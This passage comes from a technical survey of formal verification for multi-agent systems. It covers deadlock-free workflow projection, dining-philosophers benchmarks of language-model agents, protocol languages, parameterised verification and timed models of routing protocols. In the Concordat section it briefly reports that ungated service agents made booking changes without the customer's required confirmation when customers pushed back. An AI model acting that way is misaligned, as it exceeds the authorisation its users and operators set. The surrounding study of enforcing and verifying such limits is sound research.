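The difficult step is P₁; P₂, because agents may move from P₁ to P₂ at different times. The *Zipper lemma* shows that the agents still working on P₁ can always finish it in a way consistent with what the others have already done in P₂. The intuition comes from the numbering argument in the section on deadlock. Once the choices are made, the workflow's text gives all the messages one order, and every agent handles its own messages in that order. No algorithm can decide in general whether agents with unlimited queues can deadlock, but every workflow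 that passes the type checks is deadlock-free, so no separate deadlock check is needed.

Both results are about complete, finite runs, so they assume every loop ends. They also assume FIFO channels that lose no messages. If a control message were lost, its recipient would wait forever. An agent would also wait forever if a language model never returned an answer, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. This is a substantial gap because adding a timeout to a correct design can create a deadlock, as the client and server at the start showed.

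The proofs don't show that the answers are right. In another example, two language models read a patient's notes and decide whether a diagnosis such as sepsis applies. They exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a limit on rounds, and the workflow returns the agreed verdict or "unknown". The proofs rule out either model getting stuck waiting for a verdict the other never sends, but both models can still agree on the wrong diagnosis.

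### Workflows that a language model writes

Projection is especially useful when nobody knows the structure of the work in advance. A language model that wrote each agent's program separately would have to match every send with a receive in every branch. With ZipperGen, the model writes only the global workflow. ZipperGen then checks the syntax and types, projects the workflow and runs it, with the same deadlock guarantee as for a workflow written by hand.

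Bollig and colleagues tried this on a small scale. Each model had to split the calculation of (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x) among three calculator agents, for x = 2 and x = 3. The expression divides by zero when x = 3, and the instructions defined its result as 0 in that case, so the workflow needed a conditional. Each model had five runs per value of x and up to eight attempts per run, and received the error message after each rejected attempt.

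| Model | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted within eight | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini and two Qwen2.5 models | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The wrong workflows applied the zero rule only to the division and returned −10 for x = 3. All ten of GPT-4.1's workflows were valid, but four were wrong. The models are old and the sample is tiny, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about current systems. The split between the two kinds of error should persist, though, because the checker has no access to what the user meant.

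### How often language-model agents deadlock

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) offers evidence on whether capable language models need these methods. It tests them on Edsger Dijkstra's *dining philosophers* problem. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat.

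With five philosophers acting simultaneously and no messages, the deadlock rate was 25 percent for GPT-5.2, 55 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 70 percent for Grok 4.1, 77 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and 90 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that picked legal actions at random deadlocked 13 percent of the time. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed the conditions one at a time:

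| Condition | Deadlock rate |
|---|---|
| Default | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% |
| Prompt with a rule for which fork to take first | 0% |
| Philosophers act one at a time | 0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

These figures use a looser definition of deadlock than this field does. The philosophers can put their forks down, so a philosopher holding one fork is never strictly stuck. An episode counts as a deadlock if the agents enter a circular wait or run out of time. Each rate comes from 20 or 30 episodes, and no deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16 percent.

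Even-numbered philosophers reach for their right fork first, and odd-numbered philosophers reach for their left fork first. This prevents deadlock, because the philosophers can deadlock only if each holds exactly one fork. In that case, either all of them hold their left fork or all of them hold their right, and the rule prevents both. The proof covers every run in which the agents obey the rule, but a prompt cannot guarantee that they will.

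*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, gave each philosopher one turn per round, in random order, for five rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10 percent of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 percent and GPT-5.4 in 53 percent. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17 percent, but its philosophers never ate in 30 episodes, so like the server that refuses every request, it mostly met a safety property by doing nothing useful.

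### Making one agent keep to a protocol

Since a language model may ignore its instructions, some systems enforce the protocol from outside the model. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that attaches a finite-state protocol to an agent. On every turn, the library offers the model only the tools allowed in the current state and rejects any other call before it takes effect. A refund agent, for example, must verify the customer's identity, then propose a refund, and then wait for a human to approve it.

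The library checks each protocol when the programmer defines it and rejects any with a state from which no final state can be reached. It also compares a specialised agent with the agent it extends. If a programmer adds an "instant refund" tool that skips the approval, the library rejects the new agent and prints the missing steps.

Sikaroudi tested this on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another plays the service agent. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. The protocol has two states, *chatting* and *confirmed*. Tools that change the database are available only in *confirmed*, which the agent enters when the customer's latest message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah". Sikaroudi also told the simulated customers to push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation, and to say yes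 only when it asked again.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The gated agent's violation counts are zero by construction, because the same test opens the gate and counts violations. The test is also crude, since it would accept "yes, but not that one". The standard agent's violations are more informative, and Sikaroudi checked most of them by hand. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with a violation still got full marks on τ-bench, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. Neither agent broke the rule when customers were cooperative.

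The differences in tasks passed are not statistically significant. In most of the Haiku runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added three sentences about asking again to the prompt. Transfers were no longer a problem with gpt-4.1, but because the model had also changed, it is hard to tell whether the added sentences were the reason.

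Concordat governs one agent's conversation, so it cannot show that several agents are compatible. *XFlow* (2026) applies a similar gate to whole workflows by compiling a written protocol into a runtime that controls the agents' calls. *Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) works one level lower, using a process calculus to define the exact meaning of the protocols models use to call tools, such as the Model Context Protocol.

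### Changing one agent's part without breaking the rest

Protocols change after deployment, and a designer may want to replace one agent's program without changing the others. A *refinement* is a local type that can safely replace another. The aggregator that receives from p and then q can instead receive from q first, because the two updates travel on separate channels. It can also send the standard result every time, since the model store can handle either result. But it must keep accepting updates from q as long as q sends them.

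When channels are buffered, no algorithm can decide in general whether one type refines another. Li and colleagues built Syntropy, a tool that uses a language model to propose refinements and checks them at two levels. While the model writes, a fast filter discards any beginning that could not lead to a valid refinement. A slower checker then examines each finished candidate; it never accepts an invalid refinement but may reject valid ones.

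Five open models were fine-tuned on 10,800 examples and tested on 100 protocols. Without the checks, 60.4 percent of the main model's well-formed answers were valid. With the checks, 99.2 percent were valid, but the model used about three times as many tokens. Across all five models, the share of valid answers with the checks ranged from 95.6 to 99.5 percent. Much of this gain is unsurprising, because the checks and the scoring are based on the same published algorithm.

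Li and colleagues also gave the same prompts to two larger models without fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 produced refinements for 18 percent of the protocols and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 4 percent, although nearly all the refinements they produced were valid. These low rates look more like a problem with the prompt or the output format than a limit on what large models can do, because every protocol is a valid refinement of itself, so a model always has at least one correct answer to give.

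### Protocols that do not rely on message order

The approaches above treat a protocol as an order on messages, but a rival school specifies information instead. Its main language is BSPL, and *Kiko* (2026) describes the language's two kinds of constraint. Causality constraints specify what an agent must know, or must not yet know, to send a message. Integrity constraints forbid any two messages in the same exchange from containing conflicting information.

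Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, illustrate this with a purchase:

- Buyer → Seller: Request [out ID, out item]
- Seller → Buyer: Shipment [in ID, in item, out status]
- Buyer → Seller: Payment [in ID, in item, out paid]

An *in* value is one the sender must already have from earlier messages, and an *out* value is one it does not have yet and creates by sending. After the request, the buyer can pay at any time. The seller can ship as soon as it knows the ID and the item, and it can learn both from the payment if that arrives before the request. A duplicate message adds no information, so it is harmless.

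These three messages can be sent and received in twelve orders. A FIFO channel from buyer to seller would rule out the three orders in which the payment overtakes the request. The suite's verifier, Tango, checks only one of the twelve because all are equivalent for its purposes, and this takes about a millisecond. Chopra and colleagues also gave Tango a faulty version in which Shipment creates *paid* instead of *status*. Tango reported that the exchange can never finish, because no message creates *status*, and that the buyer and the seller can both set *paid*.

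In *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019) argue against relying on message order. Scribble, a practical language based on session types, assumes a FIFO channel between each pair of agents. Chopra and colleagues hold that if an agent was right to send a message, the other agent must be able to receive it whenever it arrives. Otherwise the network has to hold messages back for the application, which builds knowledge of one application into infrastructure that should serve all of them.

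They also appeal to the *end-to-end principle*, the idea that only the agents themselves can fully ensure correctness. A seller who has shipped but not been paid cannot tell whether the payment is late or the buyer never sent it. TCP, the internet's standard reliable transport, resends lost packets but cannot ensure that the buyer pays. So the seller needs its own rule, such as the one in the 2025 suite for resending the shipment notice daily, up to five times, until the payment arrives. Once agents have such rules, the suite can run over UDP, which guarantees neither delivery nor order.

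This argument is stronger for message loss than for reordering. Reminders recover a missing message, but reordering is harmless because each BSPL message carries the information needed to interpret it.

The ordering problem in the *go* and *halt* example can also occur in a commercial protocol. *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) models the checkout part of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard for AI agents that shop. The protocol's documents do not state that a customer's agent must wait for each reply before sending the next operation. If the agent sends an update and then completes the purchase without waiting, the completion may arrive first, and the merchant processes the old order.

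In the version by Christie and colleagues, a value never changes once an agent has set it. Changing an order means cancelling the checkout and creating a new one, and each completion specifies the checkout it applies to. Their agents completed purchases with Google's sample merchant through a translating proxy. The demonstration used a central server to hold the shared state, so it is not evidence that the approach works without one.

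### Where the two approaches disagree

Defenders of projection can reply that ordered delivery is easy to provide. ZipperGen's agents exchange messages through queues that the system manages, so FIFO delivery takes no extra work there. Refinement also recovers some flexibility. If a session type has the buyer pay before the seller ships, a valid refinement lets the seller ship without waiting for the payment. But a refinement cannot make an agent wait longer than the original did. A buyer who waited for the goods before paying would deadlock with a seller who still waited for the payment.

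BSPL allows a buyer to pay only after the shipment has arrived, as the suite's own sample buyer does. If the seller ships only after payment, both agents comply with the protocol, but they deadlock because the buyer never pays and the seller never ships. BSPL's verifier, Tango, does not check for this deadlock. It classifies the protocol as live because every exchange *can* be completed, whatever the agents then decide to do. A projected workflow prevents the deadlock by fixing who goes first.

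Chopra and colleagues would not fix this in the protocol, because they think a protocol must not interfere with an agent's own reasoning. They would describe the obligations separately, as *commitments*. For instance, accepting an offer commits the buyer to pay if the seller delivers by a deadline. The seller then knows that it should deliver first and who is at fault if the payment never comes, but the commitment does not force either agent to act.

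Neither approach removes the need to tell agents about choices. In a BSPL version of the planner example, the Orchestrator could not write its summary until it had either a critique or a notice that there was no review, so some agent would still have to send that notice.

Whether to fix the order of messages in advance depends mostly on who builds the agents. An organisation that writes all of them and runs them over reliable channels loses little by fixing the order, and it gets a proof that no agent will be left waiting for a message that none of them will send. A shopper's agent and a merchant's agent have different owners, who will not agree to run each other's projected code and may change their own at any time. For them, a protocol that tolerates any order of arrival is safer, provided that somebody also checks how the two agents' decision rules interact.

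## Proving a property for any number of agents

The planner's workflow names four agents, and the proofs about it cover only those four. In a swarm or an ad hoc network, every agent runs the same program, and the designer may not know how many there will be. A model checker needs a fixed number of agents, and a design that works with two can fail with three.

### How far an exhaustive search gets

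Each added agent multiplies the number of joint states, and links that can change make it grow even faster. Suppose each agent has five local states, and any two agents may or may not be in range of each other. Five agents then have 5⁵ × 2¹⁰ joint states, about 3.2 million, and ten have 5¹⁰ × 2⁴⁵, about 3.4 × 10²⁰. Verifiers call this growth *state explosion*.

Real protocols have far more than five local states, so published searches have stayed small. Fokkink and van Glabbeek list these among others:

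| Routing protocol | Nodes | Scope of the search |
|---|---|---|
| OLSR | 4 | several properties, with nodes that may misbehave |
| CBRP | 5 | comparison with a specification, using the tool FDR |
| WARP | 5 | simplified protocol, any movement, about 98% of states |
| LUNAR | 7 | a few chosen movement scenarios |

The WARP study used *bitstate hashing*, which stores only a few bits for each visited state. If two states have the same bits, the checker treats the second as already visited and does not explore the states that follow it. Searching 98 percent of the states is a good way to find bugs, but it would miss a violation in the other 2 percent, so it does not prove the property even for five nodes.

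Checking networks of a few nodes often reveals a protocol's flaws, but it can miss some. The toy forwarding protocol looped only when a third node was present. A proof for any number of agents must show that larger networks cannot have flaws that are absent from the small ones.

### Cutoffs

*Parameterised verification* means proving a property for every number of agents at once. This is difficult because there are infinitely many networks to analyse, as *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) points out. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that the problem is undecidable in general. Roughly, n agents can act as a Turing machine with n cells of tape, so asking whether some number of agents can reach an error amounts to asking whether the machine halts.

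For some classes of system, there is a size beyond which nothing new can happen. Let T(n) be the system with n copies of the same agent. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, call c a *cutoff* for a property ψ if

T(c) satisfies ψ if and only if T(n) satisfies ψ for every n ≥ c.

A verifier who knows c can check T(c) and draw a conclusion about all larger systems. Smaller systems need separate checks, because a property may hold only above a certain size. For example, two robots cannot lift a crate that takes three. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) traces cutoffs to early results by Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi on agents arranged in a ring.

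A cutoff can also limit which network topologies need to be checked. In *Analysing routing protocols*, Cortier, Degrieck and Delaune (2012) studied protocols meant to protect route discovery from attackers. A route is *valid* if every two consecutive nodes on it are neighbours, and an attack succeeds if it makes a node accept an invalid route. They proved that if an attack is possible on some topology, then one is possible on at least one of five topologies, each with four nodes.

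Kassem, Lafourcade and Lakhnech, in *A More Realistic Model for Verifying Route Validity in Ad-Hoc Networks*, extended the result to attackers who cannot share what they learn, and the same five topologies suffice. The proof shrinks any network with a successful attack in two steps:

1. The false route contains two consecutive nodes, B and C, that are not neighbours. Add a link between every other pair of nodes. The attack still works, because every message that could arrive before can still arrive, and the route is still false, because B and C are still not neighbours.
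2. All nodes other than B and C now have the same neighbours. Merge the honest ones into a single honest node and the malicious ones into a single malicious node. Four nodes remain.

The five topologies cover every way of choosing which of the four nodes are malicious and which are the source and the destination.

The protocol's checks must still succeed when the network gains links and when similar nodes merge. For example, a check that the sender is a neighbour still succeeds after links are added, but a check that the sender is *not* a neighbour can fail. The theorem covers only false routes, so it doesn't guarantee other properties such as packet delivery.

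### Broadcasting to whoever is in range

*The Cost of Parameterized Reachability in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Delzanno, Sangnier and colleagues, 2012) uses a model called *selective broadcast*, in which a message reaches only the sender's neighbours. A protocol has a finite set Q of local states, some of them initial, and two kinds of rule. The rule q —!!a→ q′ lets an agent in state q broadcast message a and move to q′, and q —??a→ q′ moves an agent in state q to q′ when it hears a.

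A configuration is a graph. Each vertex is an agent, labelled with its local state, and an edge joins two agents that are in range of each other. A run can start with any number of agents in initial states and any links between them. There are two kinds of step:

- *Broadcast*: one agent applies a !!a rule, and each of its neighbours applies a ??a rule if it has one for its current state. Everything else stays the same.
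- *Movement*: the links change to any other set of links, and all local states stay the same.

The question is whether some network, of any size and shape, can reach a configuration in which at least one agent is in a given error state.

If the topology is fixed, with no movement steps, no algorithm can answer this question for every protocol. The proof in *Parameterized Verification of Safety Properties in Ad Hoc Network Protocols* makes the agents imitate a *Minsky machine*, a program with two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. Such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can. The agents first exchange messages to find a control agent with two chains of agents attached. Each chain stores one counter, whose value is the number of agents in the chain marked "non-zero". To increase a counter, the control agent sends a request along the chain, and one more agent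 becomes non-zero. A chain can count only up to its length, but the question covers all networks, so if the machine halts, some network has chains long enough to reproduce the whole computation.

The question becomes decidable if the network has a limit on the length of its longest path, or if all agents are in range of one another. In the second case, the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. The question remains undecidable if the only restriction is that every two agents are at most two hops apart.

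Delzanno and colleagues proved that once agents can move arbitrarily, the question can be decided in polynomial time. The analysis gets easier, even though movement adds runs, because movement makes the counters unreliable. An agent in the middle of a chain can move away and take its "non-zero" mark with it, so the control agent can never be sure that a counter is zero. Message loss makes queues easier to analyse for a similar reason.

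### Running the algorithm on a small protocol

Suppose agents lend one another a tool, and all of them start out idle. The protocol has five rules:

- An idle agent can broadcast *ask*, and becomes asking.
- An idle agent that hears *ask* becomes busy.
- A busy agent can broadcast *grant*, and becomes idle.
- An asking agent that hears *grant* becomes the owner.
- An owner that hears *grant* goes into an error state, because two agents have now promised it the tool.

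The *saturation algorithm* keeps a set of local states that some agent can reach. In each round, it applies every rule whose starting state was in the set when the round began. A rule for hearing a message applies only if an agent in one of those states can broadcast that message.

| Round | Rules that add a state | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | idle |
| 1 | idle broadcasts *ask*; idle hears *ask* | idle, asking, busy |
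| 2 | asking hears *grant* from a busy agent | idle, asking, busy, owner |
| 3 | owner hears *grant* from a busy agent | idle, asking, busy, owner, error |

A fourth round adds no states, so the algorithm stops. Because every round except the last adds at least one state, the number of rounds is at most the number of states. If owners ignored further grants, the algorithm would stop without reaching the error state, proving that no network of any size can reach it.

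Three agents are enough to produce the error:

1. A, B and C are idle and in range of one another. A broadcasts *ask*. A is now asking, and B and C are both busy.
2. B broadcasts *grant*. A becomes the owner, and B becomes idle. C has no rule for hearing *grant* while busy, so it stays busy.
3. C broadcasts *grant*, and A goes into the error state.

Two agents cannot produce this error. A would have to hear *grant* from B twice. After the first grant, B is idle and can become busy again only by hearing another *ask*. Only A could send one, but A is now an owner, and owners never ask. A verifier who searched every run of two agents would therefore find no error.

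### Why the algorithm can ignore numbers and positions

The algorithm doesn't record how many agents are in each state or which of them are in range. This works because of the *copycat* argument. *Reconfiguration and Message Losses in Parameterized Broadcast Networks* (Bertrand, Bouyer and Majumdar, 2019) sets it out in detail. Given any run in which agent B ends in state q, we can add a new agent B′ that starts in the same state as B. Whenever B hears a message, we put B′ in range of the same sender, so it hears the message too. After each broadcast by B, we break every link and B′ broadcasts the same message to nobody. B′ also ends in state q, and no other agent behaves any differently.

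If one agent can reach a state, any number of agents can be in that state at the same time. When a rule needs a busy agent and an owner, some network always contains both, and movement can bring them into range. This argument fails without movement. In an example by Bertrand and colleagues, an agent has to broadcast one message and later hear another from a neighbour that is still in its initial state. In a fixed topology, the first broadcast has already moved every neighbour out of that state. If agents can move, the agent can get within range of one that did not hear the first broadcast.

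Bertrand and colleagues also counted how many agents an error needs. Their version of the algorithm adds one state at a time and keeps a total of the agents needed, starting with one for each initial state. A state reached by broadcasting adds one agent to the total, and a state reached by hearing adds two, the hearer and the sender. For the tool-lending protocol, the total is 1 for idle, 1 for asking, and 2 each for busy, owner and error, which makes 8. Eight agents are enough to occupy all five states at once, although the error alone needs only three.

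In general, if an error is reachable, it is reachable with at most 2|Q| agents and 2|Q|² steps, where |Q| is the number of local states. The tool-lending protocol has five states, so checking it with ten agents would show whether an error is reachable with any larger number. Bertrand and colleagues proved that these limits are the best possible up to a constant factor, since some protocols need a number of agents proportional to |Q|.

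### Harder questions about the same networks

The polynomial algorithm answers only whether certain states can be present. Delzanno and colleagues showed that the difficulty rises as the question becomes more specific:

| What the question specifies | Example | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| States that must be present | some agent is in the error state | P-complete |
| States that must be present or absent | some agent is an owner and none is busy | NP-complete |
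| The exact number of agents in every state | one owner, two idle agents and no others | PSPACE-complete |

The copycat argument can fail when a state has to be empty, because it leaves spare agents behind and some of them may be in that state. To prove that the problem is NP-hard, Delzanno and colleagues used a protocol in which each agent picks a variable of a logical formula and declares it true or false. Deciding whether there is a network where no variable has both values and the formula holds means solving the satisfiability problem, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

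An exact count is the hardest of the three questions, even though it leaves finitely many configurations to search, because the verifier can no longer add copies freely. Similarly, Bertrand and colleagues proved that deciding whether a *given* number of agents can reach an error is NP-complete, although deciding whether *some* number can takes polynomial time. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) notes that in other models, too, verification is sometimes easier for an unknown number of participants than for a known number.

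### Lost messages and endless runs

If each neighbour can miss a message independently, loss has the same effect as movement, since an agent that misses a message behaves as if it were out of range. Bertrand and colleagues studied a stricter kind of loss, in which the links never change and each broadcast reaches either all of the sender's neighbours or none. They proved that the same states are reachable as with movement, with the same limits on the number of agents and steps. Some errors need more agents in this version, however. In one family of protocols, three moving agents can always reach the error, but the number of stationary agents needed grows in proportion to the length of the protocol.

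These results concern safety. The basic liveness question is whether some agent can visit a given state infinitely often. Its complexity was open from 2010 until *Liveness in Broadcast Networks* (Chini, Meyer and Saivasan, 2019) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for networks in which any agent can ignore any message. The paper also gives one for the version in which every agent that keeps taking part must keep visiting the state. The number of agents is fixed during a run, so an infinite run has only finitely many distinct configurations, and the algorithm can look for a reachable loop through the state, much as SPIN does.

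The tool-lending protocol shows why reachability is not enough. An agent can go from idle to busy and back to idle, but each time another agent must *ask*, and an agent that asks never becomes idle again. With k other agents to ask for the tool, one agent can be busy k times, but no network lets it be busy infinitely often. The protocol also has a liveness failure that the saturation algorithm does not detect. If every agent that can act eventually does, the last agent to ask waits forever, because any agent still idle or busy at that point would have asked later.

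### Runs that no robot could perform

Like freely changing range sets, this model allows movements no real robot could make. Between two messages, for instance, the copycat argument breaks every link and restores it a moment later. Proofs remain valid, but the algorithm may report an error that could never happen.

False alarms are less of a problem because the same errors are reachable in a network where nothing moves and broadcasts sometimes fail. The laptops in the field experiment often missed messages, so an error that depends on unusual movements may also arise from lost messages. An engineer can also check whether an error is real by inspecting the run that produces it, which never needs more than 2|Q| agents. The bug in the tool-lending protocol is real, because it occurs with three stationary robots and perfect radios.

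The objection is decisive for properties about how many agents are in a state. One such property is that at most one robot is in a doorway. By the copycat argument, if one robot can enter, two can be there at once, so every protocol that lets any robot in violates the property in this model. Real robots at the same doorway would usually hear each other, but the model doesn't represent location, and its links can vanish at any time. Restricting movement would help, but Chini and colleagues warn that restrictions on the topology usually make verification undecidable, although reachability can still be decided in polynomial time under some slight restrictions.

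The model also needs a finite set of local states and messages, so it cannot represent a distinct identifier for every agent when the number of agents is unlimited, or AODV's growing sequence numbers. Proofs by hand or with a proof assistant remain the way to cover every network size for AODV.

### Methods for swarms

Kouvaros and Lomuscio developed their cutoffs for systems of identical agents, without modelling radio communication. Every action is either private to one agent or performed by all agents together. In their example, robots advance in lockstep, each along its own track and with a sensor that may be off by one position. The property to be verified is that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region.

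An ordinary check with the model checker MCMAS had to cover 201 states for 2 robots, about 10²⁷ for 30 and about 4 × 10⁵⁷ for 60. The check for 60 robots took 868 seconds and was possible only because MCMAS uses binary decision diagrams. With 90 robots, MCMAS did not finish within an hour. Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that the cutoff is the number of different agents that the property mentions, which is two here. Their tool checked two robots in under a tenth of a second, which proved the property for any larger number.

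The proof uses another kind of copying. Any run of a large system becomes a run of the two robots in question if one ignores the private actions of the others. Conversely, the extra robots can imitate robot 1 by repeating its private actions, so they are always ready when all robots have to act together. This works because a private action affects no other robot. It would not work for robots that broadcast to their neighbours, since every imitation would send another message. The method also excludes formulas about the very next step, because they can be used to count the agents.

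*Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) extends the approach to three classes of interaction among agents and with their environment. The later *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues) covers systems that agents can join and leave during a run. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) covers systems with any number of agents that combine neural networks with symbolic rules.

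*Counter abstraction* replaces the list of agents with a count for each local state. One version records only whether a state holds no agents, one agent or more than one, so the tool-lending protocol has at most 3⁵ = 243 abstract states however many agents take part. This loses precision because, when an agent leaves a state marked "more than one", the checker has to consider both that one agent remains and that several do. Some of the runs it explores may therefore be impossible. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, by Lomuscio and Pirovano, applies a form of counter abstraction to robots that act with given probabilities. The general problem is undecidable, so their procedure does not always give an answer.

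Another approach describes unsafe situations with logical formulas, which a solver then tests. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the example of a swarm of unknown size attacking a position that a robot cannon defends. The formula for an unsafe situation mentions only the agents involved, for instance "there are two agents in the restricted area", and leaves the number of others open. Selective broadcast with free movement can never satisfy a requirement to avoid this kind of situation, so whether such a proof is possible depends on the model.

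Some groups instead check the robots while they operate. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), each robot repeatedly computes the region it could reach and compares it with every other robot's region. The paper derives a theoretical limit of 3,968 robots from the measured running times and a checking period of half a second. This limit is the number of robots the onboard computer can handle, and unlike a cutoff, it does not show that larger swarms are safe.

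## Time and physical motion in cyber-physical systems

A *cyber-physical system*, such as a self-driving car or a robot arm, combines computing with physical processes. Askarpour, Ghezzi and colleagues, in *Formal Methods in Designing Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, stress that such a system has to do the right thing at the right time and in the right place. In one example, a worker puts parts on a pallet and a robot arm then screws them down. If the arm starts while the worker's hand is still there, the worker may get hurt, even though both the worker and the arm have done the right job.

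Physical motion also puts a deadline on messages. A router can resend a packet indefinitely, but a warning between two vehicles driving towards each other must arrive while they can still stop. A later warning can't prevent the collision, so it may be nearly as bad as a lost one.

### How long two vehicles have to talk

Suppose two vehicles approach head-on at 10 m/s each. Their radios reach 50 m and they brake at 6 m/s². A vehicle braking at rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a), which is 8.3 m here, so the pair needs 16.7 m. That leaves 33.3 m, which they cover in 1.67 s at a closing speed of 20 m/s. Every message, retry and calculation has to fit into that time.

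The eight drones in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* give realistic figures for small radios outdoors. They received only about 60 percent of one another's messages, and delays averaged 0.3 to 0.6 s. Suppose each vehicle broadcasts its position every 0.5 s, a message takes 0.5 s to arrive, and losses are independent:

| Sent | Arrives | Gap on arrival | Can they still stop? | Chance that a given vehicle has heard nothing |
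|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.5 s | 40 m | yes | 40% |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 30 m | yes | 16% |
| 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 20 m | yes | 6.4% |
| 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 10 m | no | 2.6% |

Both vehicles have to receive a warning, because if only one stops, the other still hits it. The chance that at least one receives no warning in time is about 12 percent. If neither receives a warning until the fourth message, they brake too late and collide, each moving at 6.3 m/s.

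A protocol that needs an answer fails more often. If one vehicle proposes which way to swerve and the other has to agree, each attempt takes 1 s and succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. There is time for only two attempts, and the probability that both fail is 0.41. Above 17.3 m/s, the vehicles need more than 50 m to stop, so even an instant message could not prevent the crash.

The run with the late fourth message satisfies the delivery formula because the message does arrive. But both vehicles must brake within 1.67 s of coming into range. This deadline turns "eventually brake", a liveness property, into a safety property, because a run that violates it does so at a definite moment. Checking it requires a model that represents elapsed time.

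### Clocks in a model

A *timed automaton* is a finite-state machine with clocks, which are real-valued variables that all advance at the same rate. A step can have a *guard*, a condition on the clocks that must hold for the step to happen, and it can reset clocks to zero. A state can have an *invariant*, a condition that limits how long the machine may stay there. For example, the model of a vehicle that broadcasts its position every 0.5 s has a clock x, a waiting state with the invariant x ≤ 0.5, and a step with the guard x = 0.5 that broadcasts the position and resets x. The invariant prevents the vehicle from waiting longer than 0.5 s, so it must broadcast.

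UPPAAL is a model checker for networks of timed automata that communicate by handshakes and shared variables. Because clocks have infinitely many possible values, UPPAAL searches over *zones*, which are sets of clock values described by constraints such as x ≤ 0.5 and y − x = 1. The modeller can mark states in which no time may pass and handshakes that must happen as soon as both sides are ready.

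Adding clocks to a model removes some false alarms. In the client and server design at the start, the client could time out at any moment, which led to a deadlock. If the server always answers within 3 s and the client waits for 5 s, the client never times out, so the deadlock is unreachable. If the server can take 6 s, the deadlock can occur. An untimed model gives the same counterexample in both cases.

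### Replies that come too late

*A Timing Analysis of AODV* (Chiyangwa and Kwiatkowska, 2005) used UPPAAL to check whether AODV's timers suit long paths. A node that requests a route waits 2 × 10 ms × D, where D is a constant meant to represent the network's diameter in hops. The wait doubles with each retry, and the node gives up after three attempts. Routes expire if nodes don't use them. The standard suggested D = 20, but Chiyangwa and Kwiatkowska used D = 2 to keep the model small, which gave a first wait of 40 ms and a route lifetime of 80 ms.

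A model in which every node could play every role was too big for UPPAAL beyond five nodes. They replaced it with one that had a single sender, a single destination and relays in between. Every run of the smaller model corresponds to a run of the full one, so any error they found would be an error in both. On a line of 14 nodes, numbered 0 to 13, with no message loss, they found this run:

1. Node 0 requests a route to node 13. After 40 ms the request has reached only node 4, so node 0 sends a second request.
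2. The first request reaches node 13, which replies. The second request meets this reply on its way back, and node 11, which now has a route, sends a reply of its own.
3. Node 0 stops waiting again and sends a third request, which node 7 answers.
4. The first reply reaches node 1. Its route back to node 0 is 90 ms old and has expired, so node 1 drops the reply. It drops the other two for the same reason.

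Node 0 concludes that there is no route, although every link worked throughout. On a line of seven nodes, the sender did find a route, but it expired at node 5 before the first data packet got there.

With the default of D = 20, such a failure would need a much longer path, so the problem appears sooner in the model than it would in practice. The design is still faulty, because D was fixed and networks can grow. Simulations of an existing AODV implementation produced the same traces.

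Chiyangwa and Kwiatkowska proposed that each node raise its value of D whenever it sees a message that has travelled further. Their revised model passed both checks, but this is weaker evidence than the counterexample, since the full model has runs that the smaller one lacks. Fokkink and van Glabbeek report that a later version of the standard made the waiting time depend on the network's diameter. They also describe an UPPAAL study of the routing protocol OLSR, which found that a new error message would halve the recovery time after a link breaks.

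### Routes deleted too soon

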